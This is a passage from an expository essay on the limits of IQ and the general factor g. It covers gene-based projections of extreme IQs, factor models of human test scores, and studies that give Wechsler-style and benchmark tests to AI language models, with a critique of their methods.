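The calculation multiplies the IQ's distance from the average, in standard deviations, by the correlation. Suppose, to use made-up but plausible numbers, that people can repeat five digits backwards on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the correlation with IQ is 0.5. An IQ 60 standard deviations above average then predicts a digit span 30 standard deviations above average, or 50 digits. The prediction is clear, but a memory chip can hold billions of digits without being intelligent.

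Predicting reaction time from IQ along a straight line gives impossible results at very high IQs. Suppose the average reaction time is 250 milliseconds, the standard deviation is 50, and the correlation between IQ and speed is 0.3. An IQ of 1,000 then predicts a reaction 18 standard deviations faster than average, or minus 650 milliseconds, which would mean pressing the button more than half a second before the light came on. The prediction already reaches zero at an IQ of 350. If each of those 18 standard deviations instead shortens the reaction by about 18 percent, the predicted time is 7 milliseconds, which is possible. The two rules give similar answers for most people, so data from people with ordinary IQs would do little to show which rule is wrong.

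Milliseconds are equal units, but the relation between milliseconds and IQ was measured in people whose IQs were mostly between 70 and 130. It may not continue to an IQ of 1,000, or hold at all for a mind that isn't human.

### Hsu's projection from gene variants

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) estimates that roughly 10,000 gene variants, each with a tiny effect, account for most of the inherited differences in intelligence. On that basis, he puts the IQ of a person with the favourable version of every variant at about 1,000.

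The reasoning works like coin tosses. Tossing 10,000 coins gives about 5,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 50, so 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. With many small effects, chance almost always produces a result near the middle, so the people who have lived so far show only a small part of the possible range. Hsu's rougher calculation also gives 100 standard deviations. At 15 points each, that is an IQ of 1,600, and in an essay for the magazine Nautilus he puts the figure at more than 1,000.

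The coin comparison assumes that half of all people have the favourable version of each variant. In Hsu's data, the unfavourable versions appear to be rarer, which lowers the projection considerably. He estimates that about 40 variants make a difference of one standard deviation. With the frequencies he uses, this means that an average person has around 1,600 unfavourable variants. Replacing them all would add 40 standard deviations (1,600 divided by 40), giving an IQ of 700. This result is uncertain, because Hsu reports that the noise in his data was somewhat larger than the signal.

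The projection also requires additivity, meaning that each favourable variant adds the same amount whatever other variants the person has. Hsu has evidence for this within the normal range. The IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77, and those of ordinary siblings raised apart, who share about half as much of their genetic variation, correlate at 0.38. Additive effects would produce this pattern. But Hsu also explains that genes can interact strongly and still produce differences between people that look almost additive.

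On the figures above, nearly everyone has between 1,480 and 1,720 unfavourable variants, which is within three standard deviations of the mean. The projection extends the straight line from that range down to zero. The benefit of each further replacement could shrink steadily as the count falls, and the effect would still look like a straight line across the narrow range found in people alive today.

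Hsu's best evidence that traits can go far beyond their natural range comes from breeding. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content in maize, the high and low strains differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Modern farm hens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild hens. Such progress can also reach a limit, since a hen needs about a day to form an egg.

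Maize has another advantage over IQ as an example. A breeder can weigh the oil, so "32 standard deviations" translates into grams. There is nothing to weigh for IQ, and if the scale is only ordinal, anyone may renumber it. Take the rule

new score = 100 + 200 × (1 − exp(−(IQ − 100) / 200)).

IQ scores can be rescaled in a way that keeps them in the same order and barely changes the ordinary ones. On the new scale, 115 becomes 114 and 130 becomes 128, but 700 becomes 290 and 1,600 becomes just under 300. Gene effects would be almost as additive as before within the normal range, but adding them up to project an IQ would give a different result.

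Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) complains that Hsu predicts IQs of about 1,000 without knowing what that means, and mocks the idea of turning every gene up to its maximum. Hsu himself wrote in Nautilus that it isn't clear whether IQ scores mean anything in this range, and in a second essay, *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, that we can't imagine what such a mind could do. His first essay lists some possible abilities, such as nearly perfect recall and several trains of thought at once. But he didn't derive them from the number, and they would fit an IQ of 400 just as well.

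### What a human with an IQ of 300 would be

On the normal curve, an IQ of 300 means a rank of one in 10^40, and no human population could ever be that large. Some people conclude that an IQ of 300 and an IQ of 10,000 would describe the same person, because both would mean the best brain a human can have. Human ability does have a maximum if the brain's physical limits hold. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and sends signals along its fastest nerve fibres at roughly 100 metres a second.

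Others doubt that people are anywhere near those limits. Brain size explains perhaps only a tenth of the differences in IQ, so there may be a lot to gain from better brains of the same size as well as from larger ones. Hsu's argument also suggests that very few of the possible combinations of genes have ever occurred. But even if this is right, it shows only that a much more able human is possible, not that her IQ would be 300.

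The old ratio IQ doesn't help either. It would give a score of 300 to a six-year-old who performs like an average 18-year-old. But it doesn't work for adults, so it couldn't show later whether she had kept improving or had only developed early.

Testers could design a new scale for an engineered human, using harder problems or tighter time limits. They would then have to decide how many points each improvement is worth. Two testers could agree on every problem she can solve and how long each one takes her, yet one could give her an IQ of 250 and the other 600.

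## Why one score summarizes human ability, and whether it would summarize other minds

A combined score for vocabulary, block patterns and digit span is useful only if these abilities tend to go together, as they do in people. A nonhuman mind might do very well on some of the tests and very badly on the rest, and its combined score would then be a poor guide to its ability on either group.

### How psychologists extract a general factor

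In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolboys who ranked high in classics also tended to rank high in French, with a correlation of 0.83. Even mathematics and music correlated at 0.51. Spearman concluded that all these subjects draw on one "general intelligence". Psychologists now call the statistical factor he calculated the general factor, or g.

Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of people and finds the following correlations. The numbers are made up, but their size is typical.

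| | Vocabulary | Matrices | Block patterns | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Matrices | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Block patterns | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman assumed that two tests correlate only because both depend on the general factor. A test's loading is its correlation with that factor, and under his assumption the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. To find the loading of vocabulary, multiply its correlations with matrices and with block patterns, then divide by the correlation between matrices and block patterns:

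0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64.

The loadings of the other two tests cancel out, which leaves the square of vocabulary's loading. The loading is therefore 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 for matrices, 0.6 for block patterns and 0.5 for digit span. Matrices and digit span should then correlate at 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, and they do.

Real results never fit this neatly, so computer programs look for the loadings that fit them best. Verbal tests also correlate with one another more strongly than g alone predicts, and so do visual tests. Most psychologists therefore place several broad abilities between g and the individual tests.

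A test's squared loading is the share of people's differences on that test that goes with the general factor. It is 64 percent for vocabulary and 25 percent for digit span, and it averages about 44 percent over the four tests. Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of all the differences, including those specific to one test and those due to measurement error. This method gives 57 percent for the same table. A researcher who counts only the differences that the tests share would report 100 percent. Percentages from different studies can therefore differ even if the tests are equally closely related.

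In principal component analyses of human test batteries, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), an analysis of AI test results. He also cites a study in which separately constructed batteries gave almost the same general factor, with correlations above 0.95. So for people, the choice of tests matters fairly little, as long as there are enough of them and they are varied.

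### Why one mind alone has no g

The general factor describes how people differ from one another. Tall people tend to have both long arms and long legs, so a statistician could calculate a "body size" factor from a thousand people's measurements. One person's measurements wouldn't be enough, because arm and leg length can only be correlated across a group of people.

For the same reason, g contains no information about how able a group is. If everyone in the example solved ten more problems on every test, the correlations would stay the same. If the group were a thousand identical copies of one genius, there would be no differences to correlate and so no general factor, even though every member could solve every problem.

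When people say that someone "has a high g", they mean that her weighted total is high compared with the totals of the people whose results produced the weights. The total is useful for making predictions because people's abilities are correlated. Given the correlation of 0.56 in the table, someone two standard deviations above average in vocabulary should be about 1.1 standard deviations above average on matrices. A psychologist can apply the same weights to a machine's answers and get a total, but the machine's abilities may be correlated differently, so the same predictions may not hold.

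### Four explanations of the correlations

Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the correlations. Hardly anyone disputes the summary, but psychologists disagree about the cause, and their explanations lead to different expectations about a mind designed differently from ours.

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that powers every task. Later psychologists attributed it to processing speed, brain efficiency, or a network linking the brain's frontal and parietal regions. If one of these explanations is right, human g reflects something physical about human brains. A machine's abilities could also share a common cause, such as the amount of computing it can do, but a high score on human tests wouldn't prove that they did.

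The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations can arise without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test uses a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important elements, and a vocabulary test uses 640 of them while a matrices test uses 490. On average, the two tests will share about 314. Their correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of 640 × 490, or 314 / 560, which is about 0.56.

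If block patterns use 360 elements and digit span uses 250, Thomson's model reproduces every correlation in the table. We therefore can't tell from the table whether people differ in one general ability or in a thousand small ones.

On Thomson's account, whether machines had a general factor would depend on how they were built. If engineers wrote a separate program for each test, the programs would share no elements, and scores on different tests would correlate only by chance. A single large network might use the same parts for nearly everything, which could produce higher correlations between tests than people show.

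In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary helps a child follow an explanation in mathematics. If two abilities have independent natural limits, and each ends up at its own limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other, they will correlate at 0.55 across children. Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported some direct support for the model in 2017. They tested nearly 800 adolescents and young adults twice and found that those who started with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa.

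Mutualism explains g as the result of abilities improving one another during development. An AI system whose skills improve one another during training could end up with related abilities for a similar reason. This explanation would not apply to a system assembled from finished parts.

In process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, most tests require both specialized skills and general processes, mainly attention and working memory. The general processes act as bottlenecks. Someone who loses track of a spatial puzzle halfway through will fail it no matter how good her spatial skills are, and she'll fail word problems for the same reason.

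A machine could have different bottlenecks from a person, so a test that reveals a person's may miss the machine's. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, compared people and AI models on a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and shouldn't reopen boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of a possible 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The ten AI models, all from 2025, always had that record, yet several scored near zero on the harder version with pictures. The people mostly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using information they already had.

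### Weaker correlations among high scorers

A single score also seems to summarize very able people less well than others. Spearman reported in 1927 that mental tests correlated at 0.47 on average among ordinary children and at 0.78 among children with intellectual disabilities. He called this a law of diminishing returns. In 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel divided the norm groups of two Wechsler tests into five levels of ability and found correlations about twice as high at the lowest level as at the highest. A 2017 meta-analysis by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling also supports the pattern.

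If four tests all correlate equally, a fall in their correlations from 0.6 to 0.3 would cut the first principal component's share of the variance from 70 percent to about 48. Process overlap theory easily explains such a fall in correlations. People with excellent attention and working memory rarely fail because of either, so their specialized skills matter more. Spearman's theory of a common cause needs an extra assumption to explain it, such as that each increase in mental energy helps less than the last.

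The tests may cause part of the effect. Very able people's scores fall in a narrow range, which shrinks correlations, and researchers have to allow for this, as with the Mega Test. Correlations also shrink if many people get nearly everything right. Aja Murray, Hayley Dixon and Wendy Johnson argued in 2013 that subtests with too few hard or easy items can produce the effect even if the relationships between abilities don't change.

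Even if scores on different tests do correlate less strongly at higher ability levels, the evidence comes from ordinary norm groups, in which few people score above 130. Above that, the trend could level off or continue until the tests have almost nothing in common. We can't use it to predict how abilities would relate at an IQ of 1,000, though it is evidence against the idea that a higher score always means more of every ability.

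### An AI with an IQ of 6,455

In the sixth chapter of his 2014 book, Bostrom supposes we could establish that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, a deliberately absurd number about 424 standard deviations above the human average. He thinks we would still have no idea what it could do.

His reason is that an IQ score is informative only if we know what it correlates with. People with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to do well at school and in many mentally demanding jobs. Researchers know this from following large numbers of people with each score, but they have no such data for a score of 6,455.

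Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence*, a blog's summary of the chapter, takes the example to be about abilities that today's engineers can't imagine. Bostrom also considers that the AI might be a savant, less generally able than a normal adult, with only a set of special-purpose programs that solve typical test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else".

A high score from a person rules out this possibility fairly well, because people don't have a separate program for each subtest. But if engineers built an AI to take IQ tests, its score shows little beyond its ability to take them. If they built it for something else and it had never seen such problems, the score would be better evidence of general ability, though it still wouldn't show how well the AI would run a laboratory or calm an angry customer.

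*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a forum essay, accuses Bostrom of forgetting this elsewhere in the book. When he argues that an AI could improve itself faster and faster, he treats intelligence as a single quantity. The essay objects that the ability to do nearly everything humans can do may consist of many separate skills, and that a machine could pass IQ tests and still be useless at building better AIs. One reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. That seems right, so rapid self-improvement doesn't require a general factor. But it does require the particular skills that AI research needs, and an IQ of 6,455 wouldn't show that an AI has them.

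One can test directly whether a single AI is generally able by giving it many different tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as expected performance over a range of tasks. This definition doesn't assume that an inner trait called intelligence produces the performance, and it applies to a single mind as well as to a large group. Someone still has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts.

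### General factors among AI models

Enough AI systems now exist to repeat Spearman's analysis with them. Researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) as a test. Most of the systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an early analysis of this kind in 2024, covering 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that scores on all the benchmarks were positively correlated, and that a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the differences. Ilić and Gignac called this factor achievement rather than intelligence. The benchmarks mostly test what a model has learned, and Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

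Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in scores. Every benchmark loaded on that factor above 0.76. They take this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing under different names.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used the largest sample, 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The 19 tasks included detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and recognizing shapes from computer code. The largest factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks share.

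Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first principal component accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores.

| Study | AI models | Tests | What the percentage refers to | Share of the largest factor |
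|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | All variation, factor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | All variation, factor analysis | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Only variation the tasks share | 72% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | All variation, principal components | 90% |

The share of variation that one principal component explains depends on how similar the tests are. It is typically 40 to 60 percent for people, and the models' higher share doesn't necessarily mean their abilities are more closely correlated. Krakauer's five benchmarks all consist of short written problems with easily checked answers, while a battery for people also includes timed symbol copying and arranging blocks.

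A large general factor doesn't show that the models are broadly capable either. A task that every model fails adds nothing to the correlations, because all the models get the same score on it. A general factor could explain 90 percent of the variation in a group of models' scores even if none of them could do most of what people do.

### Whether the factor is shrinking

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 percent among four later ones. He suggests that developers first took the same approach, training larger networks on more text, and then began to specialize, for instance by building models that reason at length before answering.

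Four models are far too few to establish the last step. Krakauer shuffled the scores to see what chance would produce. With seven models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component reaches 64 percent about once in 20 tries, and it would do so more often with four models. We therefore can't tell from the 64 percent figure whether there is a weakened general factor or none.

The earlier fall is better supported. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 to 77 percent, with seven models in each period. But some of the benchmarks were becoming too easy by then, and scores near the maximum lower the correlations, as they can among very able people.

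After subtracting the general component from the scores, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative. He interprets these as trade-offs, such as knowledge at the expense of programming, and takes them as another sign of specialization. The subtraction itself could produce most of this pattern. Because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one must be below zero on others. If the leftovers vary about equally, their average correlation must be about −0.25 even without any trade-offs, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The few positive correlations that remain are more interesting, including those between competition mathematics and advanced science and between school arithmetic and programming.

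### Other reasons for the correlations

In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate partly for the same reason, since newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer found that release date alone accounts for between 47 and 72 percent of the variation on each of his five benchmarks. He then compared each model's scores with those its release date would predict, much as IQ tests compare children of the same age. The general component fell from 90 to 77 percent, so the trend over time explains some of it but far from all.

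The models also learn from much the same text. That text covers many subjects, including chemistry, law and cooking, so a model trained on more or better text will know more about each. This could produce a general factor even if learning chemistry did not help a model with law.

Developers also know which benchmarks other people will look at. A company with plenty of money can improve its model's performance in mathematics, programming and science, while a small team may not be able to improve much in any of them. The correlations between benchmark scores could then partly reflect budgets. Some models have even been trained on test questions. People also prepare for IQ tests such as the Wechsler, but developers can redesign the models themselves each year to score higher.

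Kearns found that the average correlation between tasks drops from 0.64 to 0.48 when he controls for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). He argues that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is mostly a proxy for size. But his own largest factor correlates only moderately with size, and 0.48 is still a substantial correlation. Size also may not count against a general factor. If larger models are better at everything because they are larger, size is the kind of common cause Spearman was looking for.

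Kearns then fitted a model that includes size, and he also changed the scale from percentages correct to log-odds adjusted for guessing. The dominant factor split in two, with 41 and 36 percent of the shared variation. He got almost the same split, 41 and 37 percent, when he changed only the scale and left size out, so the result doesn't strongly support his view. Whether these 4,395 models appear to have one main ability or two depends on the scale, and psychologists haven't settled which scale to use for people either.

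### What AI models' general factor shares with human g

Statistically, the general factor among AI models is as real as human g. It is calculated the same way, it remains after Krakauer's correction for release date, and it helps predict a model's score on another standard benchmark. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three psychological tests, and the models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks.

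It seems to depend much more on the choice of tests, though. Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a visual pattern, have one of the highest loadings of any human test. In the same study, models' scores on a version with pictures correlated at only 0.09 with their benchmark average. A psychologist who found a correlation that low between Raven's matrices and the rest of an IQ test in people would suspect a mistake. The number for models is very uncertain, however, because the study included so few of them, and some misread the pictures before reasoning about them.

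Researchers also have a century of evidence on what human g correlates with, from school results to job performance, in a population that changes slowly. The models in these studies differ from this year's, and a factor calculated from them describes how models built between 2019 and 2025 differed from one another. A superintelligence might have a completely different design, and if there were only one, or a million identical copies, nobody could calculate a general factor for its kind.

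## What happens when AI systems take the Wechsler tests

In February 2011, IBM's program Watson beat two champions on the American television quiz Jeopardy! The psychologist Douglas Detterman, who in 1989 had found weaker correlations among high scorers and was now editor of the journal Intelligence, responded with a challenge. He and his colleagues would put together a new battery of intelligence tests, give it to Watson and report an IQ score. Programmers could see the types of question beforehand at the first level of the challenge but not at the second, and Detterman wrote that only a computer that passed the second level "could be said to be truly intelligent". He doubted that anyone would try soon.

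### The student program that scored 96

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a program that took IQ tests already existed. Pritika Sanghi, an undergraduate at Monash University in Australia, wrote it in 2003 in about 960 lines, for a project worth a quarter of a semester's work.

The program in Sanghi and Dowe's *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003) searched each question for keywords to identify its type. It could handle two types. To find the next number in a series such as 7, 10, 13, 16, it tried a few rules, including adding or multiplying by the same number each time and adding the previous two numbers. To find letters that complete one word and begin another, it searched a list of 25,143 words. Someone usually had to retype the question first. For example, "wi..nt" (one good answer is "se", for wise and sent) had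 to be entered as "2-wi-nt". The program couldn't take picture questions, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for guessing, such as a quarter of a point for a question with four options.

The program's IQ averaged 96 over twelve tests, ranging from 59 to 112.5, and it scored above 100 on eight of them. The tests came from books and websites. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) doubt that the tests' norms were reliable. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo never claimed that the program was intelligent. Like the savant that Bostrom imagines, it had routines for typical test questions and could do almost nothing else.

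Detterman could have chosen question types that no program could handle. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare such a battery to a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that visitors to a website must read to show that they are not automated programs. The battery would separate people from machines until programmers caught up, and then the psychologists would have to choose new questions. People read distorted letters without thinking, so this task presumably has a low loading on the general factor, while number series have a high one. Programs of the time could solve number series easily but had trouble reading the letters.

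Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, adds that a computer could pass even the second level without settling the matter, because psychologists have matched test items to abilities only in people.

Ohlsson and colleagues gave ConceptNet, a large collection of common-sense statements from web users, the verbal part of the Wechsler test for preschool children, which has proper norms. They wrote short programs to translate the questions. ConceptNet scored as well as an average four-year-old. It did best at vocabulary and at finding similarities, and worst on two subtests, including Comprehension, the one most closely tied to common sense. The researchers deny that ConceptNet has the verbal ability of a four-year-old, partly because its results varied so much between subtests.

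### Language models and the WAIS-IV

Language models can read the questions themselves. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave ten models the WAIS-IV, the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test. The researchers turned the examiner's instructions and the items into written prompts, with pictures for the models that could process them. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and compared them with the norms for people aged 25 to 29. The prompts kept phrases such as "Listen", and some models replied that they couldn't hear.

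Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, start from six of the same models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All six date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now history. They took four verbal subtests, three working-memory subtests and four subtests with pictures. Each group of subtests gives an index score on the same scale as IQ. These are the results for four of the models:

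| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning (pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 for working memory, the highest possible score, and 100 points lower on tasks with pictures. Of the six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest gap between the two scores, 64 points. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues (2024) report that only about one person in 1,000 in the norm group had a gap that large.

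GPT-4 Turbo's three scores average 112, one point above the IQ of the 70-year-old woman in Pearson's specimen report. Wechsler scoring doesn't use simple averages, but the comparison shows how little a total would reveal. In Picture Completion, the test-taker has to spot what is missing from a picture, such as a woman's shadow. All six models scored at the bottom of the scale on this test, and hardly anyone with an IQ of 111 scores that low.

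### Why the models have no score for processing speed

Neither study gives a Full Scale IQ, because that requires a processing speed score. People earn this score on timed pencil-and-paper subtests, by copying symbols or searching rows of them. The researchers left these subtests out because they saw no clear way to follow the procedure the norms depend on. They also left out Block Design, which requires physical cubes, but the WAIS-IV allows another subtest to replace it.

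Timing the models wouldn't have solved the problem, because their speed scores would have depended largely on how much hardware someone had paid for. A person's speed on these subtests depends on one brain, one pair of eyes and one hand, but the same language model answers faster on newer chips, or when fewer customers are using the company's computers, even though its answers are no better. A thousand copies of it could also split up the test, each taking one row of symbols.

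### A quotient based on other AI models

So many WAIS-IV scores were at the top or bottom of the scale that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a new test, the AIQ Benchmark, for the 2026 study. It has 428 items in nine subtests, most of them modelled on Wechsler's. Its digit sequences are up to 1,600 digits long, compared with a maximum of nine on the WAIS-IV. Six successive Gemini models took the test, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of them on six subtests.

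| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Algebra in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Algebra with pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Reversing digits | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Completing patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing | 53 | 63 | 80 |

Overall, the study estimates that Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering an item correctly are 52 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the older model solves an item one time in ten, its odds are 1 to 9. The newer model's odds are then 52 to 9, so it solves the item 85 percent of the time. But this factor differs widely between subtests. Calculated from the raw percentages, it is about 86 for algebra with pictures, where the newer model made one mistake in 39 items, and about 3.4 for finding what is missing.

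Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models reason better in words than with pictures, and suspect this is because of how the models are built. The two algebra subtests should be the best evidence, because they present the same kind of problem in words and in pictures. Up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results fit this explanation well. But Gemini 3.1 Pro made one mistake in each form, so the earlier gap can't have been a fixed limit of this family of models. The models still do worse on the other two picture subtests.

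The two latest Gemini models got everything right on all four of the new test's working-memory subtests, including the sequences of 1,600 digits. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect that the current version won't detect further progress, and they propose writing new items and periodically recalculating the norms from the results of reference models. A score would then depend on which AI models the testers chose for comparison.

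### Digit span in a person and in a language model

A person taking the digit span test hears the digits once, at about one per second, and then has to remember them. A language model has the digits in its prompt and can use them at every step of its answer, much as a person can copy a phone number from a sheet of paper. According to the 2024 study, having the full text gave the models an advantage on some subtests. On the AIQ Benchmark, the model only has to pick the right sequence from four options.

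The test can still show where a model has difficulty. Gemini Nano, one of the small models in the 2024 study, could repeat nine digits forwards but only three backwards, and it failed every item that required putting mixed letters and numbers in order. In a person, this pattern would suggest difficulty keeping digits in mind while rearranging them. Gemini Nano always had the digits available, so it probably had difficulty rearranging them.

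### Measurement invariance

Before comparing two groups, psychologists check whether a test measures the same thing in the same way in both. They call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, y for a particular level of the trait and g for the group. F describes how likely each result is. The equation means that people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each result, whatever their group.

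In practice, researchers often fit a simpler formula to each group's results and compare the numbers:

score = α + λ × ability + error.

The number α is the score at average ability, and λ is the number of points that each further unit of ability adds. Suppose α is 10 and λ is 2 for people on digit span, with ability measured in standard deviations. Leaving error aside, a score of 19 then indicates a working memory 4.5 standard deviations above average. Now suppose a program copies the digits. It scores 19 whatever else it can do, so its α is 19 and its λ is 0. A psychologist who applied the human formula to the program would still report a working memory 4.5 standard deviations above average.

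Sometimes only α differs, as it would if written questions added three points to every language model's score. Researchers could then still compare the models with one another, but not with people.

The clearest failures of invariance between people and language models come from personality questionnaires. *Position* discusses several, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. There is less evidence on ability tests.

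In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models text versions of 13 experiments from cognitive psychology. One was the n-back task, in which the test-taker follows a sequence and responds whenever an item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Both people and models tend to respond wrongly to lures, which match an item at the wrong distance, but the models also responded wrongly to ordinary items far more often than people do. Hou and colleagues then grouped the tasks by the abilities they are supposed to share, but these groups did not reliably predict results better than random groups did. So two tasks that both depend on working memory in people may have no more in common for a language model than two tasks chosen at random.

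Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They argue that a model's score doesn't justify any claim about a human trait until someone has checked invariance. The check requires answers from many test-takers in each group. Researchers have thousands of language models to test, but they couldn't run the check on a single superintelligence.

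### Test questions in the training data

IQ tests also depend on test-takers not having seen the questions. Publishers keep the questions secret so that people can't practise them, and Ohlsson and colleagues published only invented examples. But outsiders can't check whether real questions have leaked into the text used to train a commercial language model. If they have, the model could recall answers that a person would have to work out.

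New items, such as those in the AIQ Benchmark, make it much less likely that a model has already seen the questions, but it may still have practised on the same type of question. Sanghi's program could solve number series it had never seen because she had studied many IQ tests and programmed in their usual rules.

Writing new items helps less with vocabulary, because the answers are in any dictionary. Vocabulary is useful in an IQ test because people of the same age have usually come across many of the same words, and some have worked out more of the meanings. A language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. On the AIQ Benchmark, the models did about as well on rare words as on common ones, though the test's designers had used rare words to make the items harder.

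### Eight perfect scores

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with questions based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities. All eight models scored 100 percent on the knowledge items when a program checked whether each answer exactly matched the expected one, but only 25 to 62 percent when an AI model judged whether the same answers contained the right idea.

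Reddy calculates how likely eight perfect scores would be if the models had guessed on a 50-item test, with a 50 percent chance of getting each item right:

(1/2^50)^8 ≈ 10^−120.

Reddy takes this tiny probability as a sign that the human framework can't apply to machines. The arithmetic is correct, but it rules out only guessing. If each model had a 99.9 percent chance of getting each item right, all eight would get perfect scores about two-thirds of the time. Easy questions, memorized answers or faulty marking could all produce this result. Ruling out guessing doesn't show which of these did, or what the items measure.

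Faulty marking seems the most likely explanation for the knowledge results. An answer that exactly matches the expected one must also contain the right idea, so the judge should have given at least as many points as the program, as it did in the other three areas. In Reddy's example, a model answers that the capital of France is Paris and adds some history. That answer fails the exact match but the judge accepts it, the opposite of the pattern in the knowledge results.

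The IQ scores are also odd, because GPT-5 gets 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 121 even though the judge rated GPT-5 higher in all four areas. These results are poor evidence for Reddy's claim that human tests measure something different in machines, though the claim may still be right.

### The case for using human tests anyway

The best argument for giving human tests to machines is that the tests can reveal weaknesses. A model that can't find what is missing from a picture has a weakness, whatever the Picture Completion subtest measures in people. A Wechsler test covers many abilities, including some that an AI developer might not think to check, and its norms show which tasks most people can do.

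Ohlsson and colleagues chose a test for young children because they expected it to expose such weaknesses. One question they invented was what you should do if you see a strange grown-up lying in the street. An average eight-year-old could answer this and two similar questions well, but in 2015 they knew of no AI system that could reliably answer all three. The WAIS-IV was similarly useful in 2024. The models would have looked brilliant on their verbal scores alone, but the full set of scores showed developers that they needed to improve how the models handled pictures.

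A failure can also mislead, as when a model refuses to repeat digits because the instructions tell it to listen. Testers can reword the instructions and try again, but they have more trouble finding out whether a correct answer came from reasoning, copying or memory. Human tests are therefore most useful for machines that still do some things worse than people.

### A well-educated adult as the standard

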